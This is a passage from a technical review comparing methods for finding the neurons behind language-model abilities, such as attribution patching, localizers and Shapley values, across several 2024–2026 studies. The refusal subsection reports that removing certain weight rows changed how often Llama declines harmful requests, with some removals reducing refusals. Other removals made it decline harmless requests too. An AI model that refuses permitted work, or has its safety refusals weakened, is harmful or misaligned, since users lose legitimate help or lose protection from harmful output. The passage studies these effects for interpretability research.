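SAEs also have to be trained, and Marks and colleagues call this the main bottleneck in applying their method to larger models. A researcher who wants to follow a circuit through a model's training may need to train new SAEs along the way, whereas the neurons are already part of the model. Published SAEs reduce this work for popular models, so the objection is strongest for new or private models.

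None of this shows that each neuron has a single meaning. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested that more directly by measuring how easily one unit's excerpts could be told apart from another's. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate a whole MLP layer using rarely active features. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder features at their highest activations, but noticeably worse over their full range of activations.

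They also looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, and learned features had a clear advantage for concepts this specific. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder feature had the phrase in its top excerpt. The figure was close to zero for single neurons in the models they compared. A mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons but uses only some of them for each token, reached 20.1%.

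Many transcoder features have weights that closely match those of a single neuron. Across 13 transcoders, these features generally made up around half or more of all feature activations in the late layers, but few in the early ones. They were also the ones that tended to reappear when a transcoder was retrained from a different random start. If most of the other features change between training runs, it is harder to argue that they are the model's own units.

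Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried running the model with only the strongest neurons in each layer. After they trained a small linear correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than with transcoders, even though the neurons reproduced the layers' outputs less accurately. Without the correction the neurons did worse, so using neurons reduces the training needed but doesn't eliminate it.

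The two sides are partly answering different questions. Neurons appear to be as good as SAE features, and simpler to use, for finding a small set of units that controls a known choice. The evidence favours learned features for attaching one readable concept to each unit, especially in early layers and at lower activations. A task-based description needs only the small set of controlling units to begin with, because the task narrows down which of a polysemantic neuron's roles matters.

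### From one grammar task to other abilities

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora and colleagues, has a title that makes a general claim about language models, but its main evidence is a choice between two forms of one verb in four sentence patterns. The test sentences follow the same patterns as the training sentences. Few abilities are this simple, and a circuit for a broader one could be much larger.

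The result also holds in the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, where circuits of neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs and close in size to circuits of SAE features. Making the SAEs for the smaller model four times wider did not change the comparison much.

Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. The benchmark's score is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. RelP averaged 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.74 for random selection. But a simple form of attribution patching also averaged 0.08, and RelP beat every other method on only one of the five tasks. The units in this benchmark are whole attention heads and MLP layers,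 so the result supports RelP as a scoring method but isn't evidence about whether circuits of neurons are small.

Their study of addition is more relevant to single neurons. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. They measured this as the probability that a neuron scores higher on a random sum ending in a given digit than on a random sum ending in any other digit, where chance is 0.5. For every digit, they found a neuron at 0.9 or above, or at 0.1 or below. One neuron in layer 21 reached 0.999 for answers ending in 1, although its automatic label is about the word "and" before lists.

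Some of the many neurons searched could match a digit by chance, so Arora and colleagues ran the same search for remainders that have no special role in decimal addition, such as the remainder after division by 3. The values stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, so the digit neurons are unlikely to be chance matches, and the attribution scores revealed a role missing from the labels. But the researchers did not report how many neurons it takes to do the whole sum, which a claim about sparsity would require.

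Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence on agreement in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They used unpaired RelP to find candidate neurons in Pythia-1B, then tested them by swapping activations between the two sentences of a pair. They report that 18 neurons and one attention head carry the main signal for grammatical number. They found the circuit on sentences like "The key to the cabinet", but it also worked on other sentence structures and on natural sentences from Wikipedia, so it is less likely to depend on one template.

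Their standard was looser in part of the work, however. To compare stages of training, they counted how many neurons at the subject were needed to reach 50% on both of their measures. One of these is the share of the gap between the two sentences that a swap closes:

sufficiency = (lead before the swap − lead after the swap) / (lead on the original − lead on the counterpart).

If "is" leads "are" by 3.5 logits after "key" and trails it by 3.5 after "keys", a swap that gives the two verbs equal logits scores 3.5 / 7 = 50%. Neurons that just meet this threshold can remove the model's preference without reversing it. The number of neurons needed to reach 50% is therefore not comparable with the 200 neurons that gave nearly perfect results in Llama.

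Yao and colleagues also found that after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B chose the right verb in both sentences of 99% of pairs, using a circuit of many neurons. The circuit later shrank and came to depend on a different attention head, while accuracy stayed high. A model can therefore do the task equally well with a large or small circuit, so high accuracy does not imply that only a few neurons are responsible.

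Arora and colleagues suggest that newer designs favour small circuits, because gated MLP layers and mixtures of experts both encourage sparse activity. Pythia-1B has neither and still has a compact circuit, so gating can't be necessary. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) gives their suggestion some support, citing evidence of sparse neuron computation in a larger mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

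There is good evidence that a few hundred neurons can control a narrow grammatical choice in several models, but the evidence is weaker for abilities that involve many steps or many possible answers. Even 200 neurons are hard to understand one at a time, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that circuits of a useful size are still too large to interpret easily. They also acknowledge that researchers need better ways to group the neurons and describe what each group does.

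## Forty-six tasks: comparing the neurons that different abilities use

A circuit for one task does not show whether its neurons contribute to other tasks. A neuron that raises "are" over "is" might contribute only to verb agreement, to grammar in general, or to any choice between two words. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to score the same neurons on many tasks. Han and colleagues did this for six language models and 46 tasks, which cover language, formal reasoning, everyday physics and social understanding.

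The idea is older than large language models. In 2019, neuroscientists trained a small recurrent network, which processes its input one time step at a time, on 20 tasks. Most of the tasks came from animal experiments, such as remembering where a stimulus appeared or responding in the opposite direction. For each of the 256 neurons and each task, they measured how much the neuron's activity varied across the task's conditions, such as different stimulus positions. This gave every neuron a profile of 20 numbers, and neurons with similar profiles formed about 15 clusters.

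A neuron's activity can vary during a task without affecting the response, so the team then silenced one cluster at a time. One cluster was specialised for responding in the opposite direction. Another was used for both perceptual decisions and comparisons that rely on memory.

They also trained 256 networks with different designs. Whether clusters formed depended mainly on the neurons' nonlinear function. Over 80% of the networks whose function has no upper limit had more than five clusters, while about 80% of those whose function levels off had only two, the minimum the analysis allowed.

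### Building the tasks

Han and colleagues chose four domains because neuroscientists associate each with a different network in the human brain.

| Domain | Tasks | Example of a minimal pair | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | The actresses / The actress | stand / stands |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 = / 130 − 129 = | 3 / 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck in the bath / An iron chain in a swimming pool | floats / sinks |
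| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali gives orders to Wei / Ali gets orders from Wei | boss / subordinate |

The formal tasks consist of nine on arithmetic, four on logic, and seven on computer code and simple algorithms. Most tasks have about 1,000 pairs. The six models come from four families and have 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each model was scored only on the tasks it could do, from 35 for OLMo-2-32B to all 46 for Qwen2.5-72B.

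The researchers scored neurons with attribution patching, using the safeguards described earlier. The two versions of each item had the same number of tokens, and the model had to answer both correctly. The researchers read each neuron at the last token of the prompt and summed its scores over the task.

The pairs differ in how well they isolate an ability. An arithmetic pair changes one number, while a physical pair often replaces the whole scene, so the duck and the chain differ in weight, material and location. A model could answer many such items by word association, such as linking iron with sinking or, in a task about emotions, "won" with "joyful". Every item has a known right answer, but finding it may not require physical or social reasoning.

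### Measuring the overlap

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive scores, which came to 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest. This leaves out neurons that work against the right answer. They then compared the sets for every two tasks using the Jaccard index:

overlap = (neurons in both sets) / (neurons in at least one set).

Suppose two tasks have 2,000 neurons each and share 400. Together they have 2,000 + 2,000 − 400 = 3,600 different neurons, so the overlap is 400 / 3,600, about 11%, although each task shares 20% of its neurons with the other.

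The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. If the sets are equal in size, a task shares about 23% of its neurons with another task in its domain and about 6% with a task outside it. The difference appeared in all six models, and the tasks that overlapped most were largely the same across models.

Tasks in different domains still share far more neurons than expected by chance. Two random sets, each containing 0.1% of a model's neurons, would overlap by about 0.05% on average, compared with the observed 3.0%. Random sets are a weak baseline, however, because the high-scoring neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the middle and late layers.

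Han and colleagues also had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps. They compared these groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The result was 0.78, so the algorithm came close to recovering the domains. The researchers set the number of groups in advance, so the algorithm did not have to determine it from the overlaps.

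### Ablating one task's neurons during another

Two tasks can share neurons without depending on them in the same way, so Han and colleagues also tested every task's neurons on every other task. For example, to test the subject-verb agreement neurons on the floating task, they ran the model on the prompt about the rubber duck but gave those neurons the activations they have on the prompt about the iron chain. If the neurons help distinguish floating from sinking, the model should become more likely to answer "sinks".

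The 46 tasks give 46 × 45 = 2,070 such combinations. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the neurons came from another task in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from a different domain. The supplement's table of individual models gives slightly different averages of 23.5 and 2.7 points. The next table shows the results by domain.

| Domain of the neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost within the domain | Points lost in other domains |
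|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The overall average mostly reflects formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations and also have the largest effect. If each domain counted equally, the average within-domain loss would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9, still far above the loss in other domains.

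Language is the most clearly separate domain. The evidence for a distinct set of social neurons is weaker, because the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Neurons from the other domains also lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half the effect of the social neurons. One explanation is that the social tasks do not draw on a single ability, since they cover emotions, beliefs, goals, social roles and moral judgements.

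The size of the losses depends heavily on the replacement value. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating formal reasoning neurons lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points with the paired baseline, but only 8.0 with average activations and 6.2 with zero. The paired baseline removes evidence for the right answer and also inserts evidence for the wrong one. The large losses therefore show how effectively these neurons can mislead the model, and overstate how much it would lose without them. With all three baselines, though, ablating the neurons did more damage within their own domain than outside it.

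Han and colleagues also give an example of free writing, in which they asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model still got the physics right but made grammatical errors. When they did the same with the physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions. The answers illustrate the separation well, but this is a single case, and it set fifty times as many neurons to zero as the main tests did.

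### Shared vocabulary

Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words. The physical tasks mention objects and materials, while the social tasks mention people and feelings. Neurons that respond to these subjects could produce the same groups without contributing to any reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested this by re-sorting the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. They measured similarity in four ways, from counting shared words to comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. Sentence embeddings came closest to recovering the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap. Counting shared words gave 0.12.

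They then used a regression to predict the overlap between two tasks from how similar their prompts are and whether the tasks belong to the same domain. Belonging to the same domain predicted more overlap, whichever measure of prompt similarity they used. The coefficient for sharing a domain was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three of the measures but only 0.14 with sentence embeddings, the measure that best captures meaning. Similar wording therefore does not account for the whole result, but a better measure of similarity might account for more of it.

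GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters, provided another check on whether vocabulary alone produced the four groups. If so, the groups should also appear in GPT-2, which represents the meanings of everyday words but can't do most of the tasks. GPT-2 got both versions right on 77% of the language items, but on only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social items, where guessing would give 25%.

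The groups mostly did not appear. The overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap between domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant. Han and colleagues conclude that the groups depend on a model's ability to do the tasks and do not come from the data or the scoring method.

This conclusion goes too far. GPT-2 scored below chance because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions of an item, so it hardly responded to the difference that the scores are supposed to explain. The tasks might still group by vocabulary or format in a model that does respond to it. The sets were also tiny, with only 37 neurons each (0.1% of GPT-2's 36,864). Sharing a single neuron gives two such sets an overlap of 1.4%, which makes the averages noisy. The GPT-2 result shows that the method does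 not produce four clear groups from every model, but it can't show why they appear in the large ones.

### Shared templates and answers

Prompt format is a more serious problem. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, in which the model reads two solved examples and then a new case. In the brightness task, for instance, one example has the answer "absorbs" and the other "reflects". Pairs of these seven tasks make up 21 of the 36 possible pairs of physical tasks. Three of the social tasks also give two solved examples.

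The paired baseline removes part of this problem, because neurons that respond only to the shared instructions and examples score zero. But the format also has the model decide which example the new case resembles and repeat that example's answer. The outcome of that step differs between the two versions, so neurons that carry it out could score highly on all ten tasks, whether the subject is light, buoyancy or morality.

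If the format matters, the three social tasks with solved examples should share more neurons with the seven physical tasks than the other six social tasks do. Han and colleagues have the overlaps needed to check this but do not report the comparison. Physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains, which fits this explanation but could have other causes.

Formal reasoning has a similar problem because many of its answers are numbers, including those to all nine arithmetic tasks and to many of the items on code and number sequences. Arora and colleagues found neurons in Llama that track the last digit of a sum, and such neurons could help with any task that ends in a number. Varying the format offers some protection. Four of the arithmetic tasks write their numbers as words, so their answers begin with different tokens, and the logic tasks do not have numerical answers. It would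 help to know the overlap between logic and arithmetic alone, because those tasks look the least alike.

Some pairs may also measure the wrong part of the computation. In three of the four logic tasks, the two versions have identical premises, but one asks which statement is right and the other asks which is wrong, so the model has to make the same deduction both times. A neuron that represents only the result of that deduction would have the same activation on both versions and score zero, while neurons that apply "right" or "wrong" to the result would score highly. A high score on a logic task is therefore weak evidence that a neuron contributes to logic. Two physical tasks are similar, with questions that switch between "easier" and "harder" or "top" and "bottom". This similarity would make logic and physics look more alike, so it can't explain why they look separate.

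The reported significance tests cannot settle these questions. They compare the difference under the real domain labels with the differences found when the labels are shuffled among the tasks. A small p-value rules out a random grouping, but templates and answer types mostly follow the domain boundaries, so a grouping by format would also pass.

A better design would vary format and domain independently. Each physical or social question could appear with solved examples, as a yes-or-no question, and as a sentence to complete. If the neurons contribute to physical reasoning, the sets found for two formats of the same question should overlap more than the sets found for physical and social questions in the same format. The studies of factual knowledge controlled for multiple choice for the same reason.

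### The last token

Han and colleagues found that only language neurons are substantially present in the early layers. They take this to suggest a hierarchy in which the model first parses the sentence and then passes the result to separate reasoning systems.

The position of the changed word could produce the same pattern. In "The actresses" and "The actress", the changed word comes immediately before the answer, so neurons in the first layers can respond to the difference directly. "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =" both end in an equals sign, so neurons at that token can't respond differently to the two sums until attention has brought in information from the earlier numbers. At least three of the eight language tasks have examples with the changed word directly before the answer. To test for a real hierarchy, researchers would have to score every token or keep the last one unchanged.

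Looking only at the last token could also hide neurons that tasks share. A model might use the same neurons to work out who did what in a story about emotions and in one about falling objects, then use different neurons to choose the answer in each. The two tasks would look separate in this study, even though they share much of their processing.

The finding that language neurons barely affect reasoning needs a similar qualification. The researchers selected these neurons using distinctions such as singular versus plural. The two versions of a reasoning item often have similar grammar, so giving a grammar neuron its value from the other version may change very little. However, setting the neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores in other domains by only 0.7 points, so the choice of replacement value does not explain the small effect. These neurons seem to matter little for answering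 the reasoning questions, but the selection may have missed others that the model needs to read the questions.

### How the result depends on the cutoff

The choice of 0.1% is arbitrary, so Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with sets of different sizes. The last column of the table gives the overlap expected between two random sets of the same size.

| Share of neurons kept | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio | Expected by chance |
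|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

The difference stays statistically significant throughout but shrinks a great deal. Han and colleagues point out that large sets overlap more by chance, though this accounts for only part of the increase in overlap between domains, from 3.0% to 10.2%. They also suggest that the additional neurons are less specialised, which is probably right. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.1% of neurons lowered scores by 18.3 points within domains and 2.0 points between them, while ablating the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points.

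"Largely distinct" therefore fairly describes the strongest contributors, but not everything a task uses. Han and colleagues did not test whether the top 0.1% of neurons can do a task by themselves, although Arora and colleagues ran such a test for agreement. Without a measure of faithfulness, we cannot tell how each ability is divided between the specialised neurons and the less specialised ones.

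This matters for their broader conclusion that modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems. They argue that language models aren't under the brain's pressure to save energy, so modules must have some other advantage, perhaps that using separate neurons keeps computations from interfering with one another. The recurrent networks from 2019 are a reason for caution, because many of them learned all 20 tasks without forming more than two clusters, depending on the nonlinear function. The six language models are all transformers trained to predict text, so their agreement doesn't show that other designs would develop the same divisions.

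### Localizers: finding neurons by a contrast in activation

Neuroscientists find the brain's language network with a localizer, a test that compares brain activity in two conditions, such as reading sentences and reading lists of made-up words. Regions that respond more strongly to sentences belong to the network. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used the same contrast on language models in *The LLM Language Network* and selected the units whose activations differed most significantly between the two conditions. Setting those units to zero impaired the models' performance on language tasks.

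The researchers also tried localizers for the brain networks that support social reasoning and demanding formal reasoning. They found specialised units in some models but not in others, according to EPFL, the Swiss university where part of the team works.

Attribution patching multiplies an activation difference by a gradient. A localizer uses only the activation difference, so the evidence for a unit's role has to come entirely from the ablation afterwards.

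In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue that the ablation evidence is unreliable. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even small errors in them can badly damage a model. A method based on activation differences might select these neurons for their size, and setting them to zero would then harm the model whatever their role. The criticism of zero ablation is sound. The argument about selection is less convincing, because a significance test accounts for a unit's variability, so multiplying all of the unit's activations by 20 would not change the test's result.

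Localizers can also work well with narrower contrasts. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used a localizer to find units that respond to 67 features of English syntax in seven models. The units responded consistently across sentences with the same feature, and interventions confirmed that these units support the models' grammatical performance. Different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, drew on the same units. This matches the high overlap among grammar tasks in the 46-task study, although the localizer did not use gradients.

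### The same language tasks with a different result

Hanna and colleagues also compared ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks test what they call formal competence, or getting the form of language right, including grammar and word meaning. This doesn't include the mathematics and logic that Han and colleagues call formal reasoning. The other five test functional competence, or using language to do something, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box.

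They described each circuit by its connections between attention heads and MLP layers rather than by its neurons. For each task, they kept just enough of the highest-scoring connections to reach 85% faithfulness, on average about 0.7% to 3% of all connections. The median overlap between circuits was 15% for two formal tasks and 11% for a formal and a functional task, which gives little support to the idea of a single language module.

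The two studies use almost the same language tasks. Both cover subject-verb agreement, the gender of pronouns, words such as "any" that depend on a negative, plurals of invented words, and categories such as "flower" for roses. Han and colleagues took the last two tasks from Hanna and colleagues and added three on agreement between nouns and words such as "this" and "these". Both teams also used minimal pairs and gradients. Yet the overlap among language tasks was about ten times their overlap with other domains in one study, and less than one and a half times in the other.

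The choice of units probably explains much of this. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit included all the MLP layers, which they call a backbone. A whole MLP layer can serve every task even if each task uses different neurons inside it. They repeated the analysis with what they call neurons, but these were components of the layers' outputs, after the down-projection. The work on agreement showed that one neuron's effect can be spread over thousands of these components. Hanna and colleagues' circuits also had to be large enough to do most of the task, while Han and colleagues kept only the very top neurons, where domains differ most. Differences in model size may also have contributed.

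A separate test by Hanna and colleagues did distinguish the two kinds of competence. They ran the model on one task while keeping only the circuit for another and measured how much of its performance survived:

| Circuit and task | Median faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Two different formal tasks | 0.11 |
| Two different functional tasks | 0.14 |
| One formal task and one functional task | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

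Sorting the tasks by these results placed all five formal tasks in one group. The groups separated even more clearly when the comparison used output components instead of connections. But even within a group, one task's circuit typically recovered little more than a tenth of the performance on another. Han and colleagues found that disrupting one language task's neurons lowered performance on the others by 20 points. Both findings can hold because tasks can depend on some of the same neurons while each also needs many of its own. For the same reason, it would be misleading to call a neuron part of a language module just because ablating it harms several language tasks.

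### Attribution or task design?

Localizers gave mixed results on reasoning, while attribution patching found separate neurons for at least formal and physical reasoning. Attribution may not explain this difference, because Han and colleagues also used many narrow tasks with closely matched pairs, kept only items that the model could solve, and tested large models that performed well in every domain. Any of these changes might have improved a localizer's results too. Kryvosheieva and colleagues showed with grammar that activation differences can identify neurons with real effects when the contrast is suitable.

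Some evidence supports using the gradient. *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?* (Song, He and colleagues, 2024) used a gradient-based method to find neurons for eight existing public tasks, and confirmed that these neurons mattered by suppressing or amplifying them. In the studies of factual questions, neurons with high attribution scores also affected the answers far more than neurons with high activations on the same questions. However, those comparisons used the size of the activation rather than its difference across a minimal pair, which is a much stronger baseline.

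Han and colleagues have already recorded every neuron's activation on both versions of every item, so the deciding experiment would be simple. They could rank the neurons by activation difference alone, keep the top 0.1%, and repeat the overlap and ablation tests. If the same groups appeared and ablating them caused similar losses of accuracy, the tasks would explain most of the original result. If the groups appeared for language but not for reasoning, the gradient would have made the difference. Until someone runs that test, the 46-task study is good evidence for combining designed tasks with attribution, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

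## Removing neurons to test the scores

If an attribution score is accurate, removing the neurons it ranks highest should damage the model, and removing those it ranks lowest should do little harm. Several of the studies described so far ran this kind of test to support their own scoring method. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested seven scores this way on five language models.

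### Removing whole rows of weights

A transformer layer multiplies its input by matrices of weights, and each row of a matrix produces one number in the result. Eswar and colleagues removed rows by setting all their weights to zero. They did not retrain the model, so any change in its behaviour came from the removed rows.

In these models, an MLP neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a linear step, each with its own row of weights. Zeroing either row sets the neuron's activation to zero on every input. Two-thirds of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,376,256 rows control neurons in this way, and the rest belong to the down-projections and the attention layers.

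The seven scores were:

- random numbers;
- magnitude, the average size of the row's weights;
- Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input it acts on and adds up the products;
- mean activation, the average size of the row's output;
- integrated gradients, with 16 steps along the path;
- LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), the older technique from which RelP derives;
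- a consensus score, which averages a row's ranks under LRP and integrated gradients.

The researchers computed the scores on up to 128 short passages from Wikipedia, ranked all of a model's rows together, and removed either the lowest 30% or the highest 30%. They then measured perplexity on other passages. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which had a perplexity of 10.6 before any rows were removed. Stability is the rank correlation between a score computed on 8 passages and the same score computed on all 128.

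| Score | Stability | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Magnitude | uses no text | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 |
| Random | uses no text | 762,286 | 645,432 |

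A model that gave every token in Llama 3's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Any higher perplexity is worse than guessing uniformly, so the fourth column compares models that no longer work at all. This is a problem for the audit's main measure, the "validity gap", which subtracts the third column from the fourth and so depends almost entirely on the fourth. In Llama 3.2 1B, mean activation has a gap of 1.67 million and integrated gradients only 820,000. Yet removing the rows that mean activation ranks lowest gave the model a perplexity of 93,828, compared with 603 for integrated gradients.

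The third column is better evidence. In all five models, removing the lowest 30% by any of the three attribution scores gave a perplexity at least 48 times lower than removing the lowest 30% by any of the others. Removal by attribution score still damaged the models. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 67% to 39% with the consensus score and to 29% with LRP, slightly below the 32% for random removal. The attribution scores also did worse than some others at a lower removal rate in Gemma 3 12B. Removing the lowest 10% by Wanda or mean activation did no measurable harm there, while removing the lowest 10% by any attribution score nearly doubled perplexity or raised it further.

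Part of the advantage comes from choosing the right layers. To test this, Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer as a given score had selected, but chose them at random within the layer. With the layer counts from integrated gradients, perplexity rose to 1,301, compared with 98 for the rows that integrated gradients had picked. With the counts from LRP, it rose to 459, lower than the 830 for the rows LRP had picked. The same happened in Qwen3-8B. In this test, LRP identified the layers where removing rows does the least damage, but its choice of rows within them was no better than chance.

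The single ranking may also put the activation-based scores at a disadvantage. Wanda and magnitude give higher scores to later layers, so their lowest-ranked rows are mostly in early layers, and a model can't recover from losing much of its early layers. Removing the same share of every layer would show how well each score ranks neurons within a layer, which a researcher describing individual neurons needs to know.

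### Why a stable ranking can be wrong

A ranking can stay similar when computed on different text and still be a poor guide to which rows to remove, though researchers often trust such stable rankings. Of the five scores that use text, Wanda had the most stable ranking but did worst when Eswar and colleagues removed its lowest-ranked rows from Llama 3.1 8B. Its ranking is stable because the score depends heavily on the weights, which don't change with the text. Magnitude doesn't use the text at all, so its ranking never changes, and it did even worse. Perplexity after removing Wanda's lowest-ranked rows was about 197,000 when the score was computed on 8 passages and rose to 360,000 with 128.

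LRP was the least stable of the three attribution scores, and removing the rows it scored lowest did the most damage, so instability doesn't indicate a better score. A stable ranking shows that a score measures something reproducible, but that may have little to do with how much a row contributes.

The researchers also report that, in a second experiment, the most stable score reduced the behaviour it was meant to increase. That score was mean activation, whose ranking was the second most stable in the table. They did not include Wanda in that experiment.

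### Scoring one behaviour with matched prompts

A row can matter for predicting text in general without mattering for a particular ability, so in the second experiment Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that affect whether a chat model declines a harmful request. They paired each harmful request with a similar harmless one, scored the rows on both, and ranked them by the difference. Scoring rows on the harmful request alone would give high scores to many that help the model read the sentence or begin a reply.

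Suppose one row ranks above 90% of its layer on both prompts because it helps write any reply, while another ranks above 80% on the harmful prompt and 30% on the harmless one. The first row looks more important on the harmful prompt alone, but subtracting the harmless score from the harmful one gives it 0 and the second row 0.5. Attribution patching subtracts activations instead of final scores, but it also cancels what the two prompts share.

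Removing the rows chosen this way made Llama 3.1 8B decline 82–95% of harmful requests on two topics, hate and crime, and at most 8% of the matched harmless ones. Here the choice of individual rows clearly mattered. On crime, the model declined 93% of harmful requests with LRP's rows removed and 26% with random rows removed from the same layers. But LRP's rows also contributed to other tasks, and removing them lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. It also made the model much more likely to decline harmless requests from a harder test set.

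Removing the rows with high mean activation made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Mean activation is a weak baseline because the size of an activation doesn't indicate whether a row works for or against a behaviour. The signed difference in activation between the two prompts would have been a stronger baseline, both here and in the 46-task study. Eswar and colleagues also report that the behaviour is concentrated in MLP layers, but the concentration is mild. In Llama, 78% of LRP's top rows control MLP neurons, compared with 67% of all rows.

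LRP and integrated gradients both found rows that worked, but their top 1% of rows overlapped by only 3–6%. Many different sets of rows can therefore produce the same change, and Eswar and colleagues claim only that the rows they found are sufficient, not necessary. This much redundancy makes a model hard to study by removing one neuron at a time.

### Two neurons that can replace each other

Suppose a network's output is min(h₁ + h₂, 1), where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two neurons and both equal 1. Setting either activation to zero leaves the output at 1, so ablating one neuron at a time gives each a contribution of zero. But setting both to zero reduces the output to 0. The gradient with respect to each activation is also zero, because the output is saturated, so it doesn't show their contribution either.

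The Shapley value solves this by averaging each neuron's contribution over every order in which the neurons could be switched on. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. If both neurons start off, whichever is switched on first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each neuron gets credit for half the gain.

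For n neurons, write V(S) for the output when only the neurons in the set S are on. The Shapley value of neuron i is

average over all n! orders of (V(S with i added) − V(S)),

where S contains the neurons that come before i in the order. The values have the sum property, since the gains along any order add up to the full output minus the output with every neuron off. Neurons that add the same amount to every combination also get equal values, and a neuron that never adds anything gets zero.

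The Shapley value gives each neuron half the credit here, which seems fair, but it does the same when both neurons are indispensable. If the output is min(h₁, h₂), whichever neuron is added second gets the whole gain, so each neuron again gets half when averaged over the two orders.

| | Either neuron suffices: min(h₁ + h₂, 1) | Both neurons needed: min(h₁, h₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost by removing one neuron | 0 | 1 |
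| Output lost by removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each neuron | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 |

The last row is the loss from removing both neurons minus the two single losses. It is positive when the neurons can replace each other and negative when they depend on each other. A description of a neuron's contribution needs to include this information. "Supplies half of the answer" would fit all four neurons in the table, but removing one neuron from the left pair changes nothing, while removing one from the right pair destroys the output.

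### Removing units in many combinations

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimated Shapley values for several kinds of network by sampling random orders. They started with small networks that had 200 neurons in the hidden layer and were trained to recognise handwritten digits. Some were trained with regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. Setting the 40 neurons with the highest values to zero reduced these networks to guessing, while removing the other 160 made no difference. Without regularisation, removing the top 40 left accuracy at 50%, so those networks relied on more neurons.

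Shapley values also show that weight magnitude is an unreliable score, because whether large weights indicate an important neuron depends on how the network was trained. In networks with about 50 neurons and no regularisation, the size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its Shapley value. With regularisation, the correlation was high.

They then applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and uses two of them for each token. The researchers measured how much each of the 256 experts contributed to doing sums, naming a sentence's language, and recalling capital cities. One expert near the start of the model was important for all three tasks. Removing it cut average accuracy, originally 87.8%, by 16%, while removing the other seven in its layer made little difference.

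Experts with high Shapley values for simple sums also mattered for mathematical word problems, of which Mixtral originally solved about 65%. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values cut accuracy by 14%, and removing a single expert with a high value cut it by about as much. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. This is a good test because the word problems were not used to compute the values. However, Dixit and colleagues did not compare the Shapley values with single ablation or gradient scores, so the results don't show how much the extra combinations improved the ranking.

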